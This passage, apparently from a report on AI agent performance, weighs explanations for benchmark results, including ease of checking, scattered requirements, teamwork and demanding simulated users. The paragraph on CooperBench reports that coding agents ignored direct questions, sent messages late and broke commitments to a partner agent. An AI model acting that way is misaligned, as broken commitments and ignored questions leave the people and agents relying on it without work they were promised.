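Ease of checking is a better explanation than software, mainly for how quickly skills improve in training. It accounts for the rapid gains in both mathematics and code. It doesn't explain why agents perform so differently on SnowPR and SWE-CoWork, because test suites decide the result in both. It explains the persuasion result only if checking is defined more loosely, to include anything researchers can measure at a reasonable cost.

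The difference between SnowPR and SWE-CoWork fits better with a third explanation, that agents do well when the instructions contain what they need and badly when they have to gather many requirements and keep track of them through long work. Agents have the same difficulty outside software, in office projects with scattered context and in OSWorld 2.0's long workflows, even though programs do most of the grading there. This explanation is also consistent with success at persuasion, since each conversation is short and the other person supplies most of the context.

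This comparison is still between benchmarks that differ in many ways. SWE-CoWork's assignments are very large, and an agent might fail them even if every requirement were clear. The experiment with full requirements supports this possibility, because GPT-6 Astra passed more tests but didn't complete more assignments. Length and strict scoring could therefore explain much of the apparent trouble with missing context.

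Having to work with others also affects how well agents perform. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents work on separate features that may conflict, and tests check the result. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best agents lost nearly half their capability when they had to share work this way. They ignored direct questions, sent messages too late and broke commitments. The work was still software and was still graded automatically, so neither the subject nor the ease of checking can explain the drop.

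How demanding the other person is may matter less. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compares a neutral simulated user with a demanding one who finds fault with the agent's work. With the demanding user, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 29.3 to 25.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 29.3 to 22.7 percent, while Kimi K2.6's rose slightly. The number of exchanges nearly doubled for most models. Even with the neutral user, none of the five models resolved more than 29.3 percent of the tasks, so a demanding user can't be the main reason for the low scores. Agents failed partly because they forgot requirements and made bad assumptions, but also because they made technical mistakes in code they had understood how to write.
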